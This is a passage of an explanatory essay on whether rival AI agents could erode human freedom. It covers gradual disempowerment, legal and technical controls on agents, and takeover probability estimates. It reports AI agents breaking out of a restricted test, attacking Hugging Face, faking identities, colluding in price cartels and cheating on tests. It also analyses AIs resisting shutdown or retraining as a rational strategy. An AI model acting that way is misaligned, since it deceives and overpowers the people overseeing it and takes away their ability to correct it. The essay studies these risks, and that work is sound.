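People could also lose freedom through measures meant to protect them from the agents. A government that fears rogue agents might monitor network traffic, require permits for powerful computers and freeze suspicious accounts. In the AI Futures Project's story, inspectors similarly search for hidden data centres. These measures interfere with people directly, and they also create domination if officials use them in secret and no court can review them.

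Emergency powers often outlast the emergency, but they don't always become permanent. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended. It dropped them after a motorist refused to show his card and the judges who heard his appeal criticised the police for routinely demanding cards.

A contest between AIs might have no such stopping point, because nobody would sign a peace treaty and companies would keep releasing new agents. Officials could plausibly say every year that the danger remained.

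The controls might not have to reach ordinary people. The most capable models run in large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, so a government could inspect those and leave people's laptops alone. It would have a reason to search homes only if dangerous agents could run on cheap hardware. That is becoming more likely as downloadable models improve, though the best of them still need expensive chips.

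### Dependence on one AI for protection

The town in the earlier example probably accepted its protector for good reasons. If other AIs can break into a hospital's computers in minutes, human guards can't protect them, so the hospital needs an AI of its own. The townspeople would then lose non-domination even if the protector behaved perfectly.

How much a protector can demand depends on whether the town can switch to another. Suppose a rival would protect the town for $4 million a year and switching would cost $1.5 million. On a one-year contract, the current protector can charge up to $5.5 million before leaving becomes the better option. Without a rival, it could charge as much as protection is worth to the town, perhaps $20 million. A protector that cares more about obedience than money could give orders instead, up to the same limit.

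Rivalry therefore protects the town only while switching stays cheap. If after five years the protector holds all the town's records and runs its water supply, switching might cost $15 million. The protector could then charge up to $19 million without making any threat, almost as much as if it had no rival. Jedlička notes that technologies often become hard to replace because of money already spent, habits, and the need to fit in with everyone else. His example is railway gauges, which an 1846 law largely settled in Britain and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped settle in the United States.

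A protector's own needs may also restrain it. In the discussion of gradual disempowerment that followed *Also very rough response*, a commenter points out that medieval kings had absolute power in name but depended on rich landowners, who could remove them. An AI that needed the town's electricity or its vote on a new data centre would have to keep the townspeople reasonably content, but an AI with its own power station and robots would not have to.

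### Manipulation of voters and officials

Companies and states with competing AIs will want permits, contracts and favourable laws, and their agents could try to get them by misleading the people who decide on them. El and Zou's models became more misleading when trained to win over simulated voters. If many agents did this, elections would continue, but voters would have less control over the results.

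AI agents could influence people without owning anything, because influence doesn't require wealth. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, gives the example of anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. He says these accounts often shape right-wing debate in the United States and affect what even the world's richest person thinks.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher whose interview Qureshi summarises, thinks the harms would compound. Poorer citizens are less able to resist a loss of power, and confused citizens are less able to notice it. She argues that a small elite could gain control this way without a coup.

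It is doubtful whether agents can persuade people well enough to override all the other messages people receive. A commenter in the discussion with Kulveit suggests that even if groups favourable to humans paid for only 1% of AI-generated content, that 1% could be about as engaging as the other 99%, because people's attention is limited. Rivals would also have a reason to expose each other's lies.

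But AI agents can weaken self-government even if they don't change anyone's mind. Suppose 500 residents write to the council about a proposed data centre, and agents on each side send 100,000 convincing letters from invented residents. Neither side gains an advantage, but only about 0.25% of the letters are now real, so the council can't tell what residents want. It could require proof of identity, but residents would lose some privacy.

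### When institutions no longer need people

People have power over governments and companies partly because those institutions need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need, and with it most human influence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people's interests partly because people control them directly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
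2. They also do so because they can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better replacement for people in more and more roles, including roles that involve making decisions.
4. Companies and states that keep people in these roles fall behind those that don't, so most replace them.
5. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and direct control weakens too. Someone without wages has less to spend, and an official who relies on AI has less to fear from voters.
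6. A loss in one area makes it harder to prevent losses in the others, because wealth influences politics, laws shape the economy, and culture affects what people want from both.
7. People eventually lose so much influence that they can't recover it.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, calls voting and buying "explicit" control and the dependence on people's participation "implicit". Because that dependence is implicit, it could disappear without a change in the law.

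Suppose a government raises 90% of its revenue by taxing people's work and 10% by taxing AI companies. If every worker goes on strike for a month, the government loses 7.5% of its revenue for the year. Once the two shares have reversed, the same strike costs it only 0.8%, provided the AI keeps running. Workers still have the same right to strike, but using it puts about a ninth as much financial pressure on the government.

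The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, an ideology that made people stop working or raising children weakened the groups that adopted it, so it rarely lasted. If AI does the work, such a group could stay rich and its ideology could keep spreading.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need. People would probably lose collective self-government first, and real options only later, if at all. They might keep their freedom from interference throughout, since the argument doesn't require anyone to restrict them. It is unclear whether they would be dominated in Pettit's sense, because no single agent has to hold the power they have lost.

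The seven steps require companies and states to compete, but none requires an AI to seek power. Every AI could do exactly what its owner asked. In this argument, unlike the rest of the battleground scenario, people could lose freedoms even if the second premise were false. Training agents never to exceed their tasks would therefore not prevent that loss. Evidence that AI is replacing workers also does not show that agents will fight for control.

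Oil states offer a rough precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on oil revenue have little reason to look after their citizens, and that the same would be true of governments living on AI revenue. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose citizens have little say in government. Those two countries are better evidence that people can be comfortable without political power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, though it also still needs its workers.

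The same paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to introduce it before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax could fund incomes, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI and less dependent on the people who receive the money. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people who lived on a state income might have to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying would be the only way to get more money.

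### Loss for everyone or power for a few

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power, accepts much of this reasoning but not its conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to be competitive. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he argues that power would pass to a few people rather than to AIs.

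His main argument is about ownership. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 that an economy produces, and owners receive 40. AI then replaces all the workers and triples output. The owners now receive all 300, so people as a whole are three times as rich, but anyone who lived on wages has no income. If AIs earned wages, companies could run more copies until those wages fell to the cost of computing, or governments could tax the wages heavily.

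Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and the state. AIs may produce most films and articles, but people with money will decide which to pay for, and they will tend to copy whoever seems to be doing well. He also doubts that the few dozen people at the top of the leading companies and governments would let themselves lose power, because if alignment works, they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

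In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replies that owning something is worth little unless the state enforces the owner's rights. He also thinks AIs that work for an institution will serve the institution more than the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it.

Davidson answers that property already depends on the state. Another participant in the exchange gives a better reason to worry, pointing out that people who lose their savings will not starve if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. If nobody could earn wages, most people would be in the pensioner's position.

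The example of the king is less convincing. As a commenter points out, British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to those who resisted. This history shows that a title doesn't guarantee real power, but it does little to support the idea that rulers lose power without noticing.

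One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that the powerful might notice the loss and accept it anyway. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders did this, the rest would have to make similar deals to keep up.

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario he was criticising. In it, about 20 companies compete to build leading models, and people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down future risks. People also start to accept AIs spending some resources on goals of their own. A minority keeps using truthful AIs, but this group is less eager to start AI companies, so its share of the economy shrinks. The flattering AIs don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, which Davidson thinks the scenario needs.

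Which side is right matters less for the fourth premise than for the remedy. A former worker with no income and no political influence has lost freedom whether AIs or a few hundred shareholders are in control. But shareholders are people, so others could tax or prosecute them.

Some people doubt that such a loss would be bad. Responding to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence after the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. But aristocrats became citizens with the same votes as everyone else, while people who lost influence to automated institutions might not gain an equal share in anything.

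### The debate in 2026

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about whether people would let this happen. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat society as a passive recipient of technology. He cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He expects people whose living depends on AI to form one political bloc and people who have lost work or autonomy to form another. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

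Jedlička is right that the original argument takes too little account of resistance. But resistance works best while people can still withhold something that institutions need. The Hollywood strike was effective because studios needed writers, but the Luddites failed even though their employers still needed many of them. If institutions come to need people less each year, early protests will have more effect than late ones, but the danger will be harder to see early on.

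*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines the world in about 2049, also describes how people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision each time an institution bypasses them. They still vote and hold office, but eventually the important decisions are made elsewhere.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people care about even while people still do part of it. The paper doesn't treat relying on an AI as harmful in itself.

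Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted measure of how far human decision-making has eroded. They propose studying which coalitions can decide an outcome.

A committee of five that decides by majority shows why coalitions are useful here. If AIs hold two seats, the three people can still pass anything they agree on. If an AI replaces one more person, the remaining two can pass nothing without an AI's support, even though each still has a vote and the change looks like another small step.

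*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Without one, they can't easily distinguish AI that helps a commander think from AI that has replaced the commander's judgement.

CBS News brought the idea to a wider audience in October with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, relayed CBS's interviews and linked the danger to students who let chatbots think for them. That reliance is a real problem, but it is weak evidence of disempowerment because most of these students could still close the chatbot.

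### A simulation without people

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) seems to test directly whether AI agents crowd out human freedom. Astobiza simulated a society of simple agents in NetLogo, a program for modelling how many individuals interact. The four types of agent were cooperators, which held the group together; defectors, which pursued their own gain; super-reciprocators, which amplified cooperation; and free riders, which exploited other agents' efforts. Astobiza varied conditions such as crowding, resources, stress and the connections between agents, and tracked 12 measures of the group's behaviour.

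Agents reached a strong consensus when population density was below 0.4 and split into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only if the resource setting was at least 6. Alignment, which here means how closely the agents' behaviour converged rather than whether they served anyone's interests, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions.

In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an article about the study, Astobiza concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at aligning and optimising. But neither the article nor the study's abstract describes any people in the simulation. All four types of agent are artificial, so the simulation included no human choices to measure.

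Astobiza instead reaches the conclusion through a series of comparisons. He treats convergence among agents as a loss of individuality, and that loss as a sign of what would happen to people. He supports this with the real example of hiring software that filters applicants by fixed criteria. Such software does limit recruiters' judgement, but the simulation adds nothing to that evidence. Even the convergence was modest, since the alignment measure hardly changed between conditions.

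The finding that scarcity leads to competition is more relevant to the battleground scenario, but it also depends heavily on the simulation's rules. An agent programmed as a defector will defect, and the resource threshold of 6 has no meaning outside the model. According to the article, the simulation had 157,000 agents, but the abstract gives 157,097 as the number of iterations tracked, not the number of agents. The abstract also includes a warning against mistaking the agents' behaviour for real intelligence.

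A simulation could test the fourth premise if it included people who needed jobs, homes and a vote. Researchers could then count those people's options before and after rival agents arrived, and check whether they could still remove an agent they disliked.

### How rivals could widen people's choices

Rivals often treat people well to win them over. When Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg invited them in with offers of tax relief and freedom of worship, and about 20,000 came. They had more freedom because Europe had several competing rulers.

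AIs and the companies behind them could compete for people in the same way. A company might attract customers by promising never to read their messages, and a state might attract skilled residents by guaranteeing them a human judge. Companies could also sell agents that work for the people who buy them. The woman whom landlords' agents rejected could have her own agent appeal every decision and find the one landlord willing to take her. Davidson thinks many of the political problems could shrink if everyone had an AI that represented their interests.

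This would give people more real options, and it could reduce domination, since an agent has less power over people who can easily leave it. It would do less for collective self-government. A person who can choose between five protectors, each with its own rules, has more choice than the people of the one-protector town, but may have no say in any of the rules.

The ruler of Brandenburg wanted the refugees mainly for their skills, because war had left his country short of people. AIs will have a similar reason to seek people's support as long as people hold money, votes, land or the legal right to switch an agent off. If people lost all of these, rival AIs could compete just as fiercely without offering people anything.

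## Whether rivalry, law and oversight would protect people

The last premise of the battleground argument is that rival AIs, courts and engineers all fail to stop power-seeking agents, or act too late.

### Many AIs checking one another

The hope that rivals will restrain one another is much older than AI. Defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, James Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Congress, the president and the courts would each have the means and the motive to resist the others. Competing firms also restrain one another, though more loosely. A shop that overcharges loses customers to the shop next door.

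Some writers on AI have argued that AI systems could keep other AI systems in check. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services with narrow tasks, rather than a single agent with a single goal, and that people could use some of these services to check the work of others. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that smarter, well-behaved AIs would take down bad ones, much as police and armies do.

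The economist Robin Hanson relies more on law. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared people in a world of very capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper even among robots with strange values if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

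Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worried in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a balance between many AIs would be unstable. He would rather speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better vaccines and more secure software.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for many limited systems in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They argue that developers should embrace limited resources rather than treat them, as they usually do, as an obstacle to more capable AI.

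Rivalry can protect people only if the AIs are similar in strength and do not collude, defence is at least as easy as attack, and some of the AIs serve people.

Comparable strength is hard to maintain. Ethereum's developers have worked to stop any one program or group of operators from dominating their network, and that experience is one reason for Buterin's doubts. Rivals also have to be willing to act. Suppose a rogue agent is about to take over a booking system that ten shipping companies share. Each company would lose $3 million, and stopping the agent would cost $5 million. No company would pay that alone, even though stopping the agent would save the ten companies $30 million in total. They would need an agreement to contribute $500,000 each and someone to enforce it.

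Agents that can cooperate to stop a rogue agent can also collude against customers. Drexler would make collusion harder by using systems that differ in training and knowledge and by limiting their communication. Variety could greatly raise the chance that an agent reports a plot. If 50 agents each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 92%, compared with 5% if all 50 ran on one model and always reacted alike. Almost all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, and there is no evidence that any of them reported the attack. But variety is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies have formed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

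Whether defence is as easy as attack depends on the target. A software company can send a fix to its customers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that attackers would have the advantage in a conflict between people and AIs. Defence can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND Corporation report by Michael Vermeer, who argued that stopping a rogue AI might require a global internet shutdown.

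Even a stable balance might fail to protect people who have no part in it. In the late 18th century, Austria, Prussia and Russia were too wary of one another to let any one of them take all of Poland, so they preserved the balance by dividing it among themselves in three stages. After 1795 no Polish state was left. Rival AIs could likewise hold one another in check for decades while dividing up land, housing and electricity that people used to control. Hanson's retirees would face this danger too, since they would depend on laws they might have no power to change.

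In the same essay, Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and treated rivalry between separate branches as an additional precaution. American voters can dismiss their president, and customers can leave a shop. People living among rival AIs would need some comparable power over those AIs.

Everyone could have their own AI agent. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and check agreements for the people they serve. This would give people some power among the competing agents, but not equal power, because a landlord with a thousand flats can afford a much better agent than a tenant can.

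The tenant might also have nobody to complain to. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly but nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could find anyone with the authority to put it right. If agents on three platforms rejected the same tenant, each platform might truthfully reply that its agents had followed its rules.

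### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change what AIs gain from peace. Their model concerns AIs that are partly misaligned, able to plan around what people will do, and strong enough to have some chance in a fight. People and AIs can each attack or leave the other side alone. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The scores below are the ones Salib and Goldstein use:

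| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and score 1,000 each, when they could have scored 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein stress that only the order of the scores matters and acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

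They trace the problem to ownership, because a company may replace its AI with one that serves the company better. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and the threat of legal punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because people could cancel it later and the AI would have little reason to rely on it.

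Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, and both sides would lose the value of future bargains if they fought.

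Suppose this trade is worth 300 a year to each side and has a 90% chance each year of continuing for another. Its expected value is 300/(1 − 0.9) = 3,000, which raises the value of mutual peace to 6,000 for each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If the chance of continuing falls to 80%, trade is worth only 1,500 and peace 4,500, so attacking becomes the better choice again. An AI that expects people to become useless soon would therefore have little reason to delay an attack.

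Even with trade, each side has to trust the other, because a side that holds back while the other attacks still gets nothing. With trade worth 3,000, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when AIs have rights, but they think rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

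Property would also make AIs more powerful, because they could spend their earnings on better chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a very capable AI would prefer trade to war if it stood to lose a lot in a war and people were still useful to it. People could be useful even if the AI did everything better. For example, an AI might earn $100 an hour from research and take one hour to service a computer, a job that takes a technician four hours. If the technician charges $15 an hour, the AI can pay $60 for the job and spend the hour it saves earning $100, which leaves it $40 better off.

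Salib and Goldstein accept that this would end if AIs ran short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. An AI might then lose more by keeping people alive than it gained from their work. They also suggest that courts should stop recognising an AI's property if the AI uses its wealth to become more dangerous.

Their reply deals mainly with catastrophic violence, but AIs that own property could reduce people's freedom without violence. If AIs owned 1% of all wealth, and their share grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of all wealth in about 30 years. An AI could also keep its fortune indefinitely, whereas people die and their heirs often divide or spend what they inherit. A government could tax the AIs if it still answered to voters rather than to the owners of most of the country's property.

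The model also treats all AIs as one player. In a battleground, AIs could get much of what they need by trading with one another, which would give them good reason to keep the peace among themselves but less reason to keep it with people.

Nobody has tested the proposal on AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war than isolated ones. This gives the idea some support, but Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Legal rights might make AIs' dealings less likely to go badly by making conflict less attractive, but they could also make people more likely to lose freedoms by letting AIs own more of what people need.

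### Companies that AIs would run

A second legal proposal keeps people as the owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest insist that they stayed within their instructions.

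The proposed remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI would need a secure digital key to take legally valid actions for the A-corp. The AI in charge could give its copies narrower permissions, letting one view network settings but not change them, and another spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank check almost instantly whether an agent had the authority it claimed.

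Courts could seize the A-corp's property without deciding how many agents were involved. Having property at stake would also give the managing AI a reason to be careful about handing full control to an agent with different aims, which could spend everything or break the law at the A-corp's expense. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money, leaving mostly those whose agents pursue compatible goals.

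Omohundro and Bostrom saw AIs' need for resources as a source of danger, but Arbel and colleagues see it as a way to control them. A court could fine an A-corp or dissolve it, and without money or chips its AIs could do very little. An AI that secretly copied itself elsewhere would struggle to rent computers, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

Financial penalties work only on AIs that have to pay for what they use. The agents in OpenAI's July test ran on the company's own computers and had no money to lose. A fine could still have made OpenAI more careful, but it would have given the agents no reason to stop. An agent that had stolen chips or a government's support would be even harder to control.

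An AI might also obey the law until it was rich enough to ignore it. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could at least watch an A-corp grow and confiscate its assets. They add that other A-corps would profit from a lawful market and so would have a reason to help stop one that turned against it. They also consider the objection that A-corps could gradually take over the economy, and answer that people could tax and regulate them. That answer assumes that voters will keep real power over their governments, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

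The proposal could also make other parts of the battleground more likely. Arbel and colleagues expect it to encourage many separate A-corps, which the first premise requires. Those best at guarding and increasing their resources would survive, so the market could favour the kind of agents that the second premise is about.

Much of the technology for a register already exists. Browsers check websites' digital certificates billions of times a day, and office software routinely gives employees different permissions. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose governance depends on software. This is good evidence that a register is practical, but not that fines would deter AIs. A register's rules would have to be stricter than those for ordinary companies. Arbel and colleagues note that companies created in the United States were exempt in March 2025 from reporting their true owners to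 the federal government.

Law could instead hold a group of agents responsible as a group. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) interview the philosopher Christian List about whether his account of companies and states as agents also applies to swarms of AIs. Even if it does, a court would still need something to confiscate, and an informal swarm might own nothing.

### Rules and tests for groups of agents

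Some measures do not require a new kind of company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts them by who can act. An insurer that runs every agent in its claims department can change or stop any of them. On a marketplace shared by several companies, each company controls only its own agents and has to rely on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. A careful company can therefore protect itself fairly well within its own operations and still be harmed elsewhere by agents it doesn't control.

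Human approval is one of the simplest controls within a company, but it takes a lot of time. If 10,000 agents each made 50 decisions a day and every decision took a minute to check, the company would need about 1,040 full-time reviewers. If it checked only the riskiest 1%, it would need about ten, but it would have to know in advance which decisions were risky. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overload human overseers and may come to exchange messages that people can't read. They add that some methods of oversight depend on features of today's models that may not last.

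Common rules address a separate problem, which is that well-behaved agents may lose to those that ignore the rules. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Fewer boats will probably turn back next time. For this reason, Bariach and Law argue that developers should work as seriously on the conditions in which agents meet as on the agents themselves. A harbour authority could remove the advantage by confiscating the ten catches, without changing any captain's values.

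Another option is to limit how far trouble among agents can spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe markets of agents as more or less "permeable", depending on how closely they are connected to the human economy. They expect a highly permeable market to emerge without anybody planning it. In a less permeable market, agents might trade computing time for credits that nobody could exchange for money, so that a crash would not affect people's savings. The paper also considers auctions as a fair way to divide resources, though an auction for hospital appointments would be fair only if every patient's agent started with the same budget.

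The main measures would weaken different premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | Premise it would weaken | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for every agent | Law and oversight fail | Certificates work for websites, but agents in AISI's test invented people and shared fake accounts |
| Limited permissions | Many agents seek power | An agent cannot lock out a rival without the necessary access, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test |
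| Shared rules with penalties | Agents' dealings go badly | Long experience with human markets, little with AI agents |
| Tests of whole groups | Agents' dealings go badly | Vaid's group tests exposed cheating that tests of single agents would mostly have missed |
| Separate markets for agents | People lose freedoms | Only a proposal |

Limiting an agent's permissions would restrict how much power it could get but would not change its goals. OpenAI's later test of ChatGPT's usual protections gives some direct evidence that ordinary safeguards help. Testing agents in groups can reveal a problem, but someone still has to fix it before release. Reid and colleagues include group testing among the methods researchers still need to develop.

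Oversight also depends on what investigators are allowed to see. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack made major findings only after OpenAI gave it more complete data. The AI agents that helped read the records repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident in their conclusions. A regulator that relied on data selected by the company and summarised by an AI could easily miss the most important facts.

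Protection also depends on speed. Hugging Face locked the agents out six days before OpenAI detected the attack, so the victim's defences worked sooner than the developer's oversight. Legislation takes much longer, and Salib and Goldstein warn against expecting the law to adapt by itself when it is needed. Defences against a sudden attack have to be in place beforehand. When agents gain power slowly, courts and voters have more time to act, but they may not see a reason to until the agents are hard to remove.

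The premise that nothing would stop the agents in time is therefore far from certain. Several defences already work in part, and an agent would have to get past all of them. But the most ambitious defences are still only proposals, and the others have mostly been used against agents whose goal was to pass a test rather than to keep power.

### When controls on agents restrict people

Bariach and Law compare agents without common rules to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live in constant strife because no power rules them all. Hobbes proposed that people give up some of their freedoms to a sovereign. John Locke later objected that this was like fleeing from polecats and foxes only to be devoured by lions. A government with complete control over AI agents could likewise be more dangerous to people than the strife it prevented.

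Identity checks show how this might happen. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to have credentials for economically significant actions, and would punish businesses that failed to check them. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. But once people used agents to bank, rent a home and apply for work, an official who could suspend an agent's credentials would have great power over its owner. The official could use this power against a journalist or a political opponent as easily as against a criminal.

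Arbel and colleagues would protect privacy much as credit cards do. A shop would see that an agent had valid credentials but would not normally learn whom it worked for. Investigators could find out through a legal process, so the system would protect people from the state only if judges were willing to refuse its requests.

Strict rules could also favour those who are already powerful. If registering an agent cost $500 a year, a landlord with a thousand flats would pay 50 cents per flat. A tenant might go without an agent and have to deal with the landlord's agent unaided.

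Locke's worry is weaker if no single body holds all the power. Baronchelli points to markets, where different institutions have different powers. One agency could register AI agents, another could investigate them, and only a court could suspend them, after hearing from their owners. In Pettit's terms, people would then be less exposed to domination because they could effectively challenge the controls.

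Governments could also apply the strictest rules only where agents can do the most damage. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their proposal that would cover areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. A bank's agent would need credentials to move money, but a tenant's agent could still write to the landlord about a broken boiler without them.

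## How likely the scenario is

An argument can have five convincing steps and still reach an unlikely conclusion. Estimating how likely the battleground scenario is requires assigning a probability to each premise and combining the probabilities correctly, which is harder than it looks.

### Multiplying the premises

The calculation starts with the probability that many capable agents act at once and none dominates. The next factor is the probability that many of them seek power if that is true, and so on:

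P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Each number stands for a premise, and the bar means "given". The result is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if every factor is 0.8, and about 0.03 if every factor is 0.5. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance should therefore think the scenario probably won't happen. Moderate disagreement about each premise also leads to about a tenfold difference in the scenario's estimated probability.

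The premises also need a date and a scale, because rival agents are much more likely to control who can rent a home in one city by 2040 than to control most of the world's institutions by 2028. They also need a definition of freedom. Someone who accepts Pettit's view that unchecked power over people makes them unfree, even if nobody uses it, will find the fourth premise more likely than someone who counts only actual interference as a loss of freedom.

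Suppose Ann estimates the scenario's probability for the whole world up to 2040. She gives 0.6 to a lasting balance between agents, 0.7 to widespread power-seeking, 0.6 to harmful dealings, 0.4 to people losing freedoms and 0.3 to every defence failing. Multiplying these gives 3%. Ben agrees with her first three figures but gives 0.7 to people losing freedoms and 0.6 to every defence failing, so he gets 11%. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is realistic, because experiments have tested how agents behave far more than they have tested what happens to people's freedom.

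The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in 2021 for a related argument, that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. He split it into six premises, gave them probabilities between 40% and 95%, and got about 5%. By 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. His argument covers a takeover by one AI as well as by several, so neither figure applies to the battleground scenario.

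### How the multiplication can mislead

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise doesn't prove that an estimate was wrong. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the later stages should rise.

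The battleground premises are linked in a similar way. Suppose governments and AI companies are equally likely to manage AI well or badly. If they manage it badly, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if they manage it well, each has a 10% chance. Each premise is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

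This is ten times as high, because the premises tend to be true or false together. The formula gives the right answer only if people estimate each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Anyone who assumed four of these premises should have concluded that management was bad and given the last one 90%.

Links between premises can also make the scenario less likely. The first premise requires evenly matched rivals, and if such rivals restrain one another, it is less likely that all defences fail. Suppose each of these two premises is 50% likely by itself. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both hold, but if all defences fail only 20% of the time when rivals are evenly matched, the correct chance is 10%.

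The multiplication can also mislead because people could lose the same freedoms in other ways. Suppose the battleground has a 3% chance, a takeover by one AI 5%, a seizure of power by people using AI 5%, and gradual disempowerment 10%. If no two can happen together, the chance of losing freedom in one of these ways is 23%. A reader who saw only the 3% might conclude there was little to worry about.

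### What the estimates of 2026 are about

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most widely reported estimate. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge, much as humans are today, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

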